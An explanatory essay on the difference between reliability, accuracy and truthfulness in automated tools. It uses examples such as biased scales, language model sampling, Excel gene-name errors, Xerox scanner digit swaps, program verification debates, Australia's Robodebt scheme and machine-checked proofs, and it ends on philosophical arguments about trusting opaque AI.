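# Reliability and truthfulness in automated tools, and whether engineering can supply truthfulness

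## What reliability, accuracy and truthfulness mean

Engineers call a tool reliable when it gives consistent results and does what its makers designed it to do. Truthfulness is primarily a quality of speakers, who are truthful when they try to find out what is true and then say it. In ordinary talk the two overlap, because people call an informant reliable when the informant's statements keep turning out true. But consistent results can still be wrong. A kitchen scale that always reads exactly 20 grams too heavy will show 520 grams every time someone weighs a 500-gram bag of flour.

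Something similar can happen with a calculator, an accounting system or a chatbot. Whether engineers can prevent it depends on exactly which property they are asked to build in. The word "reliability" doesn't identify that property clearly, because people who measure things, engineers and people who study knowledge use it differently.

### Three meanings of "reliable"

In measurement, reliability means consistency, which is technically called precision. The *International Vocabulary of Metrology* (2012), published by the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML), defines precision as how closely repeated measurements of the same or similar objects agree under stated conditions. Precision does not depend on the object's real weight. Trueness is how close the average of infinitely many repeated measurements would be to a reference value, and accuracy is how close a measured value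 is to the true one. The kitchen scale, which is always off by 20 grams, has perfect precision and poor trueness. Metrologists call this a systematic error, meaning one that stays constant or varies predictably, so anyone who knows about it can subtract it.

Finding the fault is harder. A cook who weighs the flour a hundred times gets 520 every time, and may well become more confident in the result. The vocabulary distinguishes repeatability (same instrument, operator and place, over a short time) from reproducibility, where the instrument, operator and place all change. The faulty scale passes any test of repeatability, so the cook needs a neighbour's scale or a weight of known mass to reveal the fault.

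Engineers call something reliable if it performs to specification without failure. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a risk framework that NIST, the US standards agency, is now revising, follows an international standard in defining reliability as the ability to "perform as required, without failure" for a given time under given conditions. What is required depends on the specification, the statement of what a device or program is supposed to do, and whoever writes it can set the requirement low. If the maker of the kitchen scale promises only that it will stay within 25 grams, the scale performs as required.

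In the theory of knowledge, a reliable source is one that mostly yields true beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* uses the word in this sense when describing the debate over what reasons a listener needs for thinking that a speaker's reports are likely to be true. Reliability in this sense depends on a source's truth rate, the share of its statements that are true.

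Each of these properties can be present without the other two. Suppose someone tests three scales with the same 500-gram bag and counts a reading as true if it is right to the nearest gram. The first scale is biased and shows 520 five times in a row, although its maker promised to stay within 2 grams. It is consistent, but it violates its specification and its truth rate is zero. The second is a cheap scale whose maker promised only to stay within 30 grams, and it shows 478, 523, 507, 491 and 529. Every reading meets the specification, but the readings span 51 grams and none of them is true. The third is a good scale with a loose battery contact, and its maker also promised 2 grams. In twenty weighings it shows 500 nineteen times and 0 once. Its truth rate is 95%, but it fails its specification, and the standard deviation of its readings (the usual measure of spread) is about 110 grams, compared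 with about 20 for the cheap scale. Most cooks would still tolerate the third scale's error because they would notice the zero and weigh again, whereas the first scale's 520 looks like a plausible weight.

It is simplest to use "reliability" for consistent results and performance to specification, and "truth rate" for the share of true outputs. A truth rate means little without a stated class of cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a similar objection from the philosopher Elizabeth Fricker, that it makes little sense to ask how reliable testimony is in general, because people are very good at speaking truly about their own taste in music and often much worse on politics. A friend might be right in 98 of 100 statements about music and 60 of 100 about politics. If nine in ten questions are about music, the friend will be right about 94% of the time. If nine in ten are about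 politics, the figure drops to about 64%, though the friend has not changed. Even the biased scale does well in one class of cases. A cook who adds sugar to the bowl and subtracts the first reading from the second gets the right weight of sugar every time, because the 20 grams cancel out.

### Accuracy, truth and validity

Accuracy comes in degrees. A scale that is 2 grams out is more accurate than one that is 20 grams out, although both show the wrong weight. Truth in the everyday sense is all or nothing. A statement is true if things are as stated, and otherwise false. A number on a display is neither true nor false until somebody takes it as a statement, and people can take it in several ways. If the scale that is 20 grams out shows 520 for some flour, the statement "The flour weighs 520 grams" is false, but "The flour weighs about half a kilo" is true. A tool's truth rate therefore depends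 partly on how strictly its users read its output.

Philosophers have long disputed whether truth consists in correspondence to the facts, coherence among beliefs or something else. People can use the word in its everyday sense without settling the dispute. In *Truth and Truthfulness*, the British philosopher Bernard Williams (2002) points to many everyday truths about objects, what people are doing and the past. He grants that someone can always contest a particular one, but holds that such statements are very often true and that people can know they are.

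A tester can measure a tool's accuracy only by comparing its output with a reference, which may itself be wrong. The OIML vocabulary treats the true value of a quantity as unknowable in practice, and NIST gives a definition of accuracy that allows for closeness either to the true values or to "the values accepted as being true". The difference matters little for a certified weight, but it matters more for a list of questions and model answers, because a tool that reproduces the mistakes in the answer key will score as perfectly accurate. A high score on easy questions is also weak evidence of accuracy on hard ones, and NIST asks testers to choose cases that represent the conditions of expected use.

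Validity is how well an output fits the use someone makes of it. NIST defines validation as objective evidence that a tool meets the requirements of a specific intended use. A tool can measure something accurately and still mislead a user who wanted to know something else. For example, a scale accurate to the gram doesn't show whether a melon is ripe.

NIST's list of the characteristics of trustworthy AI starts with validity and reliability and includes safety, security, transparency, privacy and fairness, but not truthfulness. The omission is understandable, since "truthful" has usually described people, and truthfulness requires something that no measurement of outputs directly records.

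### What truthfulness adds

Williams divides truthfulness into two virtues, Accuracy and Sincerity, which he capitalises in the book to mark them as technical terms. His essay *Why Philosophy Needs History*, in the London Review of Books, describes accuracy as the qualities that go into getting one's beliefs right, and sincerity as honestly expressing those beliefs to other people. Williams applies "accuracy" to a person's habits, whereas metrologists apply it to a result. Since a careless guesser can arrive at an accurate figure without having the virtue, "care for accuracy" is a safer name for it.

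Williams derives accuracy and sincerity from an imagined small society without writing or elaborate technology. Its members are in different places at different times, so each can see things the others cannot, and all gain by pooling what they know. The group needs care for accuracy because sloppy observers would fill the pool with false beliefs. It needs sincerity because people have motives to hide things. A hunter who has found prey, for example, may prefer to keep it for himself and his family. Williams treats care for accuracy as more than a skill, since it takes effort and some resistance to wishful thinking. He sees sincerity as largely spontaneous, a readiness to say what one believes, rather than a matter of will. The members of his society are people with beliefs and "not just recording devices", and whether a machine could be sincere is a separate dispute.

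Williams argues that usefulness alone would not sustain this arrangement. Individuals often gain by keeping the truth from others, so people must also come to think that telling it is good in itself. Colin McGinn, who reviewed the book for The New York Review of Books in 2003, objected that an account of what a virtue is good for cannot show that it is good in itself. Queloz (2018), in *Williams's Pragmatic Genealogy and Self-Effacing Functionality*, replies that some practices serve their function only if people engage in them for other reasons. On this reading, truthfulness is useful because truthful people tell the truth without first asking whether doing so is useful. This explains well why a society would want such people, but McGinn could still ask whether it makes truthfulness good or only makes it useful to have truthful people around.

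Truthfulness does not guarantee truth. A review of Williams's *Truth and Truthfulness* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews imagines someone who shouts a warning about a bear whenever an enemy approaches in a convincing bear suit. The warning is careful, sincere and useful, but false every time. McGinn's review describes the opposite case, a gambler convinced by wishful thinking that he will win the lottery, who then wins. McGinn concludes that the virtues of truthfulness lie in respecting the evidence rather than in reaching the truth. Williams's answer is that evidence only counts as evidence because it bears on whether something is true. Both can agree that truthfulness describes how a source forms and states its beliefs, while a truth rate measures how many of its statements are true.

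Honesty requires less than truthfulness. An honest person says only what he or she believes, but may have formed that belief carelessly. McGinn gives the example of a cigarette company executive, who lies if he knows the evidence of harm and denies it. If he has wishfully ignored the evidence and sincerely believes cigarettes are harmless, his denial is honest, but he is not truthful, because he took no care to find out.

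A person can also be honest in this strict sense and still mislead people. Saint Athanasius was rowing down a river when he met persecutors who asked him where the traitor Athanasius was. He replied, "Not far away." His answer was true and he believed it. Williams sees no great moral difference between such a trick and a lie, because listeners rely on more than the literal content of what someone tells them.

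The table below applies these ideas to four sources. The calculator works properly, the stopped clock has a twelve-hour dial, and the witness looked carefully but in bad light.

| Source | Consistent? | Performs to specification? | Truth rate | Honest? | Truthful? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator | Yes | Yes | Close to 100% for arithmetic, allowing for rounding | Not applicable, on the ordinary view | Not applicable, on the ordinary view |
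| Stopped clock | Yes | No | 2 minutes in the 1,440 of a day | Not applicable, on the ordinary view | Not applicable, on the ordinary view |
| Sincere but mistaken witness | Yes, repeats the same account | No specification exists | Zero on the point at issue | Yes | Yes |
| Careful expert | Mostly, but revises answers on new evidence | No specification exists | High within the field | Yes | Yes |

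A clock that is always five minutes slow is never right, but anyone would prefer it to a stopped clock because its readings are always close. A truth rate doesn't reflect this closeness, since it counts only correct readings. An expert has to be less consistent than a stopped clock, because she should change her answer when the evidence changes.

### Language models

A language model is a program that developers train on large amounts of text to continue text, and then train further to answer questions and carry out tasks. In the first stage, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) in a stretch of text. The training software then adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The trained model answers a question by continuing the text from the question. It computes the probabilities, and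 the software picks a token, often with some randomness, and adds it to the text. This cycle repeats until the answer is complete. If a model gives Canberra 93% and Sydney 7% after the words "The capital of Australia is", and the software picks in proportion to those figures, about seven answers in a hundred will be false even though nothing has malfunctioned. Many current systems write out long reasoning or consult a search engine before they answer, but they generate their text by the same cycle.

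This makes the engineer's notion of reliability awkward to apply. Chip makers raise the clock speed until errors appear and then warn customers not to run the chip that fast. *In Large Language Models We Trust?*, an opinion column in Communications of the ACM, argues that nobody has found comparable limits on prompts that would guarantee a language model's answers are free of hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements. A hallucination resembles the scale's 520 more than the loose battery's 0, because nothing about it prompts the user to check.

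The terms "calibration" and "abstention" describe how a source handles its own uncertainty. A source is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often its claims are true. For example, about 80% of the claims it makes with 80% confidence are true. (In metrology, calibration means checking an instrument against a standard.) A source abstains when it declines to answer, for instance by saying "I don't know".

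Good calibration does not require a high truth rate. Someone who calls coin tosses with 50% confidence is perfectly calibrated and wrong half the time. Abstaining can raise the truth rate of the remaining answers, but it can also withhold true ones. For example, a model answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. If it abstains on the 30 it is least sure of, and 66 of the other 70 answers are right, its truth rate rises from 80% to 94%. Its user avoids 16 false answers but also loses 14 true ones.

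Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, tested a way to choose which answers to withhold. They trained simple classifiers to separate true statements from false ones, using only the numbers that a model computes internally as it processes a sentence, and then kept the answers that a classifier rated as correct. The method works only if the model's internal numbers track truth, and not every model's do. In Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, classifiers trained on affirmative statements did better than chance on the negated versions in all six subject areas, though beating chance is a low bar. In the smaller and older Llama-2-7B, they failed in all six. Earlier researchers had attributed such failures to the classifiers, but Bao and colleagues attribute them to the model, because the same simple classifiers worked on a more capable one.

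## How a correct program can give false information

A correct program can still lead its user to a false belief, because it cannot repair every mistake that people make before and after it runs. Someone may record or enter figures about the world incorrectly. The specification may contain mistakes, and so may the model it relies on, which is a simplified picture of the part of the world that the program deals with. The user may also misinterpret the output.

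### Wrong input

Charles Babbage, who designed mechanical computers in nineteenth-century England, recalled that members of Parliament had twice asked him whether the right answers would come out if someone put the wrong figures in. He wrote that he could not grasp the confusion of ideas behind the question, but he gave a partial answer. He said he could build his Analytical Engine so that, once an operator had set the question, anyone could stop it and move its number wheels to other digits, and the next calculation would still be right. This would protect the calculation from interference, but not from an operator who set the wrong question.

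Programmers can make an accounting system reject some bad input, such as a payment dated 31 February. But if a clerk types $450 instead of $540, the program can't detect the mistake from the number alone, and the total will be $90 too low. Brian Cantwell Smith's *The Limits of Correctness* (1985) describes a false alarm in the US missile-warning system. An operator had loaded a computer with a training tape of a simulated Soviet attack. That computer then happened to take over from the main machine, and staff briefly mistook the simulation for a real attack.

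Software can also alter correct data as it is entered. Excel turns entries that look like dates into dates, which suits most offices, but some human genes had names such as SEPT2 and MARCH1. *Gene name errors are widespread in the scientific literature* (Ziemann, Eren and El-Osta, 2016) describes how Excel by default changes these to 2-Sep and 1-Mar. Excel stores a date as a count of days from the start of 1900, so a researcher who imports SEPT2 in 2016 and later reformats the column as numbers gets 42615.

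In *Gene name errors* (2021), Abeysooriya, Soria and colleagues searched the supplementary files of genomics papers published from 2014 to 2020. Their software flagged 3,470 of the 11,117 papers that had gene lists in Excel format. They opened the files by hand and confirmed errors in 3,436 papers, or 30.9%. The 2016 study, which found errors in 704 of 3,597 papers from 18 journals, attracted a good deal of attention, but the yearly share of papers with errors hardly changed, from 30.1% in 2014 to 31.4% in 2020.

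These percentages count papers with at least one error, so they don't measure how often a single entry is wrong. A list of 20,000 gene names in which 27 have become dates is 99.9% right. Some scientists have argued that the errors hardly affect a paper's conclusions. Abeysooriya and colleagues are more worried that the errors arise silently and that reviewers are unlikely to spot them among thousands of correct rows.

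According to Engadget's *Scientists rename genes because Microsoft Excel reads them as dates*, the committee that names human genes eventually renamed 27 of them in a year. MARCH1, for example, became MARCHF1. In *Control data conversions in Excel for Windows and Mac*, Fifadra (2023) announced that Microsoft had made settings for controlling the conversions broadly available, but Excel still converts data unless the user switches the conversions off.

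### A specification that leaves something out

Excel's date rule did what its designers wanted, though not what geneticists wanted. A program can also meet its specification without doing what the specification's own author wanted. Smith imagines a programmer who wants to split a number into factors and specifies that, given a number C, the program must produce A and B such that A × B = C. The programmer proves that the program meets this specification and tries it on 14, expecting 2 and 7, but it returns 1 and 14. The programmer adds that neither answer may be 1, and a new version, also provably correct, returns −1 and −14.

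Longer specifications have the same weakness. Smith describes a buyer who orders a refrigerator that stays between 3 and 6 degrees and uses no more than 200 watts. The buyer would not think to add that it must not fling projectiles at whoever opens the door. A human supplier fills such gaps with common sense, but a conventional program follows only the rules programmers have written.

A gap like this caused Xerox scanners to replace digits. In 2013 the German researcher David Kriesel found that the company's WorkCentre machines were changing numbers in his scanned documents. In one building plan, a room dimension changed from 21.11 metres to 14.13, according to ITPro's *Xerox rushes to patch number swapping scanning flaw*. The software had replaced pieces of the picture rather than misread the digits, since Kriesel had switched text recognition off.

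The cause was a compression method called JBIG2. As Cluley explains in *Amazing Xerox scanner flaw can mangle numbers in your documents*, the software reuses one small image patch in place of another that looks similar, as long as the resulting error is not "too high". In small type a 6 and an 8 differ by only a few dots, so a patch showing one can end up where the other belongs. The copy is still very close to the original when measured in dots, but someone scanning an invoice or a list of drug doses cares about the digits. The altered digits are also perfectly sharp, so they don't prompt the reader to check, as blurred ones would.

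Kriesel's *Conference call with Xerox* reports that Xerox deliberately sacrificed data integrity for smaller files at the lowest of three quality levels, called "normal". On that setting the scanners met their specification, but few customers would have accepted it if they had understood it. A Xerox vice-president also said that no substitutions would occur at the factory settings. Slashdot's *Xerox Confirms To David Kriesel Number Mangling Occuring On Factory Settings* reports that Kriesel reproduced them there, so the scanners did not always work as Xerox described.

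### What a proof of correctness proves

On 5 October 1960 the American early-warning station at Thule, in Greenland, signalled that a large group of Soviet missiles was heading for the United States. Officials conferred informally and decided that an attack was very unlikely, because the system was new, international tension was not especially high, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York. The moon had risen and set off the alarm by reflecting the radar signals, which the designers had not foreseen. Smith, who takes the story from a 1972 book that cites newspaper reports, asks whether a proof that the system was correct would have prevented the alarm.

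Such proofs come from program verification, a branch of computer science that uses mathematics to show that programs meet their specifications. A specification states only what the result must be, while a program gives the steps for producing it. A proof of correctness shows that any system that follows the program will satisfy the specification.

Both documents describe the world using the same model. Suppose the designers' model of the sky contains missiles, aircraft and random noise, but no moon. They specify that the alarm must sound whenever the radar echoes fit a certain pattern, and they prove that the program will sound it. If the moon's echoes fit that pattern, the program will sound the alarm when there are no missiles, yet its behaviour will be correct and the proof sound.

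Smith concludes that "correctness" is a misleading word for what these proofs establish, and proposes "relative consistency" instead. The proofs show that two formal descriptions, the specification and the program, agree. When they disagree, the specification is no more likely to be right than the program, and in practice people adjust both until they match. Simulations have the same limit because people build them from models too, so a simulated sky without a moon would not have set off the alarm.

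Perhaps the designers should have included the moon, but Smith argues that every model must leave things out, because one that contained everything would be too complicated to use. His example is traffic lights with metal detectors under the road, which often fail to respond to bicycles because they contain too little metal. Engineers can correct for bicycles once they know about the problem, but they cannot prove that nothing else is missing.

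This argument casts more doubt on some models than on others. Smith grants that warehouse stock and aircraft approaching an airport are easier to model than negotiations between people. He also thinks attempting a proof is useful, because programmers have to state their model explicitly and often find bugs along the way. The gap nearly disappears in mathematics, where the subject matter is itself abstract. A calculator that meets a sound specification for addition gives true sums, but whether a sum is the right amount to charge a customer depends on more than arithmetic.

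In *Program Verification: The Very Idea*, the American philosopher James Fetzer (1988) identified a gap between a program and the machine that runs it, whereas Smith had asked how a model relates to the world outside the computer. People can prove things about an algorithm because it is a logical structure, but a running program is a physical process, and no proof based on its text can rule out a failing circuit. Fetzer concluded that a completely reliable, general method for guaranteeing how programs perform was "not even a theoretical possibility".

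Ten verification researchers replied in an angry letter, *Editorial Process Verification* (Ardis, Basili and colleagues, 1989), calling Fetzer's article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous". They said he had attacked a straw man, because the field did not aim to guarantee absolutely how a program would run on hardware, and its papers carefully set out the limits of proof. They pointed to work on compilers, operating systems and hardware designs. They also argued that Fetzer's reasoning, if sound, would count against most of theoretical computer science.

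Fetzer answered that he had not called verification useless. He distinguished absolute verification, which is conclusive but applies only to abstract structures, from relative verification, which applies to physical systems but is never conclusive. He was arguing against Tony Hoare, one of the field's founders, who had written that people can in principle work out all the consequences of executing a program from its text by deduction alone. Taken literally, that cannot be true of a machine that can break. Both sides accepted that a proof leaves some doubt about the physical machine, so much of the quarrel was about what verification researchers had promised.

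In a mailing-list message titled *Fetzer*, Peter Ladkin (2019) refutes the stronger claim that verification is impossible. To verify a program is to compare it with a specification. If the specification is one that every program trivially satisfies, the proof takes one step. This shows that people can verify programs, but it does not address Fetzer's doubt about physical machines. It also supports Smith, since a program can be proved correct against a specification that requires nothing of it.

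Nancy Leveson, a software safety expert who had signed the letter against Fetzer, later came close to Smith's position. In a column that egdaylight quotes, she wrote that formal verification "can show only the consistency of two formal models", and that almost all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements.

### Robodebt

Robodebt, the Australian government's automated scheme for recovering overpaid benefits, was a costly example of a bad model. It ran from July 2015 to November 2019. Entitlement depended on income in each fortnight, and recipients reported their earnings fortnightly, but the tax office held income figures for longer periods, usually a year. The Federal Court of Australia (2021), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, describes how the system spread the tax office's figure evenly over the fortnights under review and compared the result with what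 each person had reported.

Suppose a woman earns $2,000 in each of the first 13 fortnights of the Australian tax year and then loses her job. For the next 13 fortnights she earns nothing, truthfully reports no income and receives benefits. The program divides her annual total of $26,000 by 26 and shows an income of $1,000 in every fortnight. The total and the division are both correct, but the fortnightly figure is $1,000 too low while she is working and $1,000 too high while she is not.

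The two errors cancel over the year, but she claimed benefits only in the second half, when the figure was too high. Suppose the rules reduce her benefit by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above $100 a fortnight. An income of $1,000 a fortnight would reduce her benefit by $450, so the government appears to have overpaid her by that amount in each of 13 fortnights, or $5,850 altogether, although she actually owes nothing.

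Averaging gives the right fortnightly figures only for people whose income stays constant. Peter Whiteford, a social policy researcher who analysed benefit records for a royal commission on the scheme, reported on Austaxpolicy in 2023 that few recipients with earnings had a stable income over the year. The share was fewer than 3% of those on youth payments, around 5% of those on the main unemployment benefit and 5% to 10% of those on parenting payments. More than 80% of those whose income varied were at times more than $200 a fortnight above or below their average. Deanna Amato, whose 2019 test case led the government to admit that the scheme was unlawful, had a year much like the one in the example. She had worked full-time for six months and then stopped to study.

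The radar's designers had not anticipated the moon, but a benefits agency would have known that some people work irregularly. In 2021 the Federal Court said that the flaw should have been obvious to the responsible ministers and senior officials, though it saw little evidence that they had known the scheme was unlawful. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found, in *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), that one official had intentionally misled another department in 2015, while officials were preparing the proposal for Cabinet, and that a second had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. Relying on false information, the Ombudsman concluded that year that the scheme was operating consistently with the law.

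Under Robodebt, officials also in effect treated a mismatch between averaged and reported income as a debt, when it was a reason to make enquiries. The agency invited recipients to explain the mismatch and demanded repayment if they failed to disprove the debt. At Thule, people had looked at an alarming output and asked whether it was plausible. Robodebt reduced that kind of human investigation and left recipients to find the evidence, sometimes for income earned many years before.

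According to the Federal Court, the government unlawfully claimed at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about $751 million from 381,000 of them. These totals count debts with no proper legal basis, though some people may have owed part of what the government claimed. The government promised refunds and agreed to pay a further $112 million in a settlement the court approved in June 2021. In June 2026 a judge approved another $475 million in compensation, and The New Daily put the total cost to the government at more than $2.4 billion (*Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*, 2026).

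Testing the software against its specification could not have exposed the problem, because the specification included averaging. Someone who knew about work and benefits could have seen the problem at once. Whiteford wrote about averaging in 2017, but thought then that the agency "couldn't possibly have done that". The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that agencies document the assumptions behind such measures and make the rules and algorithms of automated decisions available to independent experts.

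### When the computation itself is wrong

Rechecking the arithmetic exposed the fault in Intel's Pentium processor, though it would have found no error in Robodebt. In 1994 the American mathematician Thomas Nicely noticed errors in his work on prime numbers and traced them to the way the chip divided. Dividing 4,195,835 by 3,145,727 gives 1.33382 to five decimal places, but the faulty Pentium gave 1.33374. Multiplying the chip's full answer by 3,145,727 gave a number 256 less than 4,195,835. Five entries in the lookup table that the chip used for division held 0 instead of 2.

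Intel estimated that the fault would affect about one in nine billion random divisions. The defective chip's results were therefore true far more often than Robodebt's income figures, even though the chip was incorrect and the Robodebt program met its specification. Once Nicely noticed the error, anyone with another computer or a pencil could confirm it. Bugs do more harm when people cannot easily recheck the results, as happened with the British Post Office's Horizon accounting system.

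Verification works well for problems like division because everyone agrees on the right answer and engineers can specify it precisely. A proof about the chip's design would have exposed the missing entries, and chip makers used such proofs more after the Pentium affair. Fetzer's objection still applies to each physical chip, since a proof about the design does not rule out a manufacturing defect.

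### Machine-checked proofs

A proof can itself contain mistakes, especially if it is long. Mathematicians and engineers can guard against these with a proof checker, a program that tests whether each step of a formally written proof follows from the axioms, definitions and earlier steps. In Lean, a widely used proof checker, a fairly small core program called the kernel does the final checking. Someone who trusts the kernel does not need to trust whoever wrote the proof, which is particularly useful when an AI system wrote it.

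The checker establishes that the formal statement follows from the axioms. People still have to judge whether that statement expresses what they meant, and the symbols can mislead them. Lean defines subtraction on the natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) so that the result is never negative, which makes 3 − 5 equal to 0. Lean will therefore accept a proof that (3 − 5) + 5 = 5, although in ordinary arithmetic the answer is 3. The proof contains no mistake, but a reader who overlooks the definition will misunderstand the theorem.

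A wrong definition can also make a theorem empty. Suppose an engineer wants to prove that a banking program never sends the same payment twice, but accidentally defines "payment" so that nothing counts as one. The theorem is then true and easy to prove, but it doesn't protect the bank's customers.

The AI-found proofs of 2026 make this division of labour important. In September, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof, found by AI agents, that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can "blow up" to infinite speeds under a smooth outside force (Live Science, *"Why would you ruin your career?"*, 2026). In November, the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof of blowup with no outside force, also with a computer-checkable version (Terence Tao, *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...*, 2026).

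These are different theorems, though a headline could summarise either as "Navier–Stokes equations can blow up". A checker can confirm both proofs, but readers who want to know whether a proof answers their own question have to check what the formal statement assumes about the force and how its terms are defined. The checker cannot do this part, but it spares them from following the whole proof, which is usually much more work.

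Even a theorem that expresses exactly what its author meant is a theorem about equations. The Navier–Stokes equations treat a fluid as continuous, but water consists of molecules. So a proof that speeds become infinite in the equations does not show that water in a pipe can reach infinite speed.

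## When a tool's track record justifies believing it

A proof checker lets people accept a long proof without following it, but few everyday tools come with a comparable check. People believe a weather forecast or a chatbot's answer mainly because earlier ones were right. Philosophers disagree about when a good record justifies that belief, especially with language models.

### Process reliabilism

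In 1979 the philosopher Alvin Goldman proposed that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. The process might be looking, remembering or reading a display, and it is reliable if it tends "to produce beliefs that are true rather than false" (Goldman, quoted in Schmidt and Blatt 2026, *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*). Philosophers call this theory process reliabilism.

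A woman who glances at a stopped clock just when it shows the right time has a true but unjustified belief, because people who read stopped clocks usually end up wrong. If the clock were working, her belief would be justified even if she didn't know how clocks work. This view of justification is externalist, which means that facts the believer is unaware of can justify a belief. A child who enters 17 × 23 into a calculator and reads 391 has a justified belief, even if the child can't explain why calculators work.

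A justified belief can be false. If a tool is right 94% of the time, and that is reliable enough, its users are justified in believing its false answers as well as its true ones. Reliabilists also require a belief to be true for it to count as knowledge.

The theory suits tools well, since how often a tool's answers are true does not depend on whether it understands or means them. It is less helpful to someone deciding whether to believe a particular answer, who must first work out which class of answers to consider and how often the tool's answers in that class are true.

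### The generality problem

Each use of a tool belongs to many classes. Someone who asks a chatbot about a rare disease is using a chatbot, asking about medicine, and asking about a rare disease, and the truth rate may differ for each. Under Goldman's theory, one of these rates determines whether the belief is justified, but the theory gives no rule for choosing which. Philosophers call this the generality problem.

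Suppose a tool is right 98% of the time on common questions, which make up 90% of its use, and 58% of the time on rare ones. Out of 1,000 questions, 900 are common and the tool gets 882 of them right. It also gets 58 of the 100 rare ones right. That makes 940 correct answers, so its maker can truthfully advertise 94% accuracy.

But 94% is an average across two kinds of question with different rates, and the output doesn't show which kind the user has asked. If a justified belief requires a rate of at least 90%, an answer to a rare question meets the requirement when it is classed as "an answer from this tool" but not when it is classed as "an answer to a rare question". Rare questions make up a tenth of the use but produce 42 of the 60 false answers.

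The narrowest possible class is no help, because it contains one question, asked once. Its truth rate is either 100% or zero, so "justified" would mean no more than "true". A sensible user would take the narrowest class for which there is good evidence. But users often don't know that a question is rare, since a question about the dose of a seldom-prescribed drug looks much like one about aspirin.

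In *On trusting chatbots*, the philosopher P. D. Magnus (2025) describes the same difficulty in practice. Magnus argues that a single reliability percentage for chatbots would make no sense, because reliability depends on the product, the topic and the wording of the question. Companies also change their models between conversations. When a chatbot stops giving an answer that people have ridiculed, it may have improved generally, or its makers may have fixed only that answer.

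### Opaque tools and computational reliabilism

Someone who knows how a simple tool works can often predict where it will fail. An engineer who knows that a traffic light detects metal can guess that it will miss bicycles. Failures are much harder to predict when a process is epistemically opaque, a term the philosopher Paul Humphreys introduced. A process is opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know everything about it that bears on whether to believe the result. In *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, Schliesser (2026) describes opacity more practically as the inability of whoever is responsible to survey the steps from input to output in time.

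By Humphreys's definition, a calculator is opaque to most of its owners but much less so to its designers. A large language model is opaque to its designers too, because each answer depends on calculations with billions of numbers that nobody chose individually.

An opaque tool can still be useful. Schliesser's *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise* (2026) traces Humphreys's interest in opacity to Monte Carlo simulations, which estimate a result by running a model many times with random numbers. Physicists used some of these simulations even though nobody could inspect them in practice.

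In 2018, Juan Durán and Nico Formanek proposed computational reliabilism, the theory that a belief based on a computer's results is justified if it comes from a reliable computational process, even an opaque one. They wrote about simulations, and Durán later extended the theory to machine learning. Unlike Goldman, they also expect people to give reasons for thinking the process is reliable, and they list four sources of such reasons.

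Four kinds of evidence could justify believing a program that forecasts floods. The first is verification and validation, which means checking that the program solves its equations properly and comparing its forecasts with measured floods. The second is robustness analysis, in which testers vary the assumptions slightly and see whether the forecast holds. The other two are the program's history of successes and failures and the knowledge of experts. None of the four requires anyone to follow every step of the calculation.

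Schmidt and Blatt accept much of this but argue that Durán and Formanek left out the people who interpret a computer's output and form beliefs from it. A robot's screen might show "door, 100%". A novice may take this to mean that the object is certainly a door, while a developer who knows the system's limits will be more cautious. The developer's way of interpreting the same output produces a higher proportion of true beliefs.

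Schmidt and Blatt apply the point to KIARA, a German project to build robots for emergencies such as dirty bombs. The robot maps radiation, but its mapping program is designed for solid sources, and not all radiation sources are solid. A police officer who doesn't know this could read a clean map as proof that a contaminated laboratory is safe. In the example of common and rare questions, a user who spots every rare question and looks it up elsewhere relies on answers that are right 98% of the time, while a user who believes everything relies on answers that are right 94% of the time.

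Some philosophers argue that how often a tool must be right before we are justified in believing it depends on the stakes. In a well-known pair of cases, a man remembers that his bank opens on Saturdays, so he puts off depositing a cheque. If a delay would cost him a small fine, many people would say he knows the bank will be open. If a delay would be disastrous, they would say he ought to check, even though his evidence is the same. Other philosophers reply that the stakes change what he should do, but not what he knows. On either view, an error rate of 2% may be fine for a pub quiz but is too high for drug doses.

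Few users can test a robot or a language model themselves, so Schmidt and Blatt want independent certifiers to do it. Developers would give the certifiers a "construction model" listing the main design choices, the problems they foresee and what they have done about them. This is a partial concession to critics of opaque systems, because a track record covers only the cases people happened to try, and certifiers need some idea of how a tool works to guess which other cases to test.

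Certification should work best for products that stay the same. A certificate from March is weak evidence about a chatbot that its maker changed in May. The certifier must also be independent, since a maker can be wrong about its own product, as Xerox was about its scanners.

Scientists who rely on AI face a similar dispute about responsibility. Koskinen, in *We Have no Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, starts from the view that scientists can trust only those who can take responsibility for their choices. On this view, if nobody can understand everything a neural network has learned, no colleague can vouch for it. *Of Opaque Oracles* responds by using AlphaFold2, a program that predicts protein shapes, to argue that scientists can rely on an opaque system without this kind of trust. Robertson (2025), in *AI, Trust and Reliability*, also argues that a sound inductive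 basis can justify trust in an AI system that nobody can explain.

AlphaFold2 is a favourable case, however, because laboratories can determine a protein's shape by experiment and compare it with the prediction. The program also gives a confidence score for each part of the shape, which helps users tell strong predictions from weak ones. Someone who asks a chatbot about local history usually has neither advantage.

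### Pritchard's argument from safety

The British philosopher Duncan Pritchard thinks that even a very good record can fall short. Pritchard (2026), in *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, grants that generative AI, which includes language models, gives accurate information with high probability. The argument against trusting it runs as follows:

1. Trusting a source means, at the least, relying on it for true information.
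2. Relying on something is appropriate only if the result is safe, meaning that it could not easily have failed to happen.
3. Knowledge also requires safety. People know something only if they came to believe it in a way that could not easily have led them to a false belief.
4. Generative AI could easily give false answers, even though most of its answers are true.
5. It is therefore not appropriate to trust generative AI, and people who believe something only because it told them so do not know it.

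The second premise is that safety differs from probability. Pritchard imagines a parachute that opens 99% of the time but has a design flaw that makes it nearly fail every time someone pulls the cord. Few people would trust it. Pritchard argues that skydivers carry a second parachute because two could not easily both fail.

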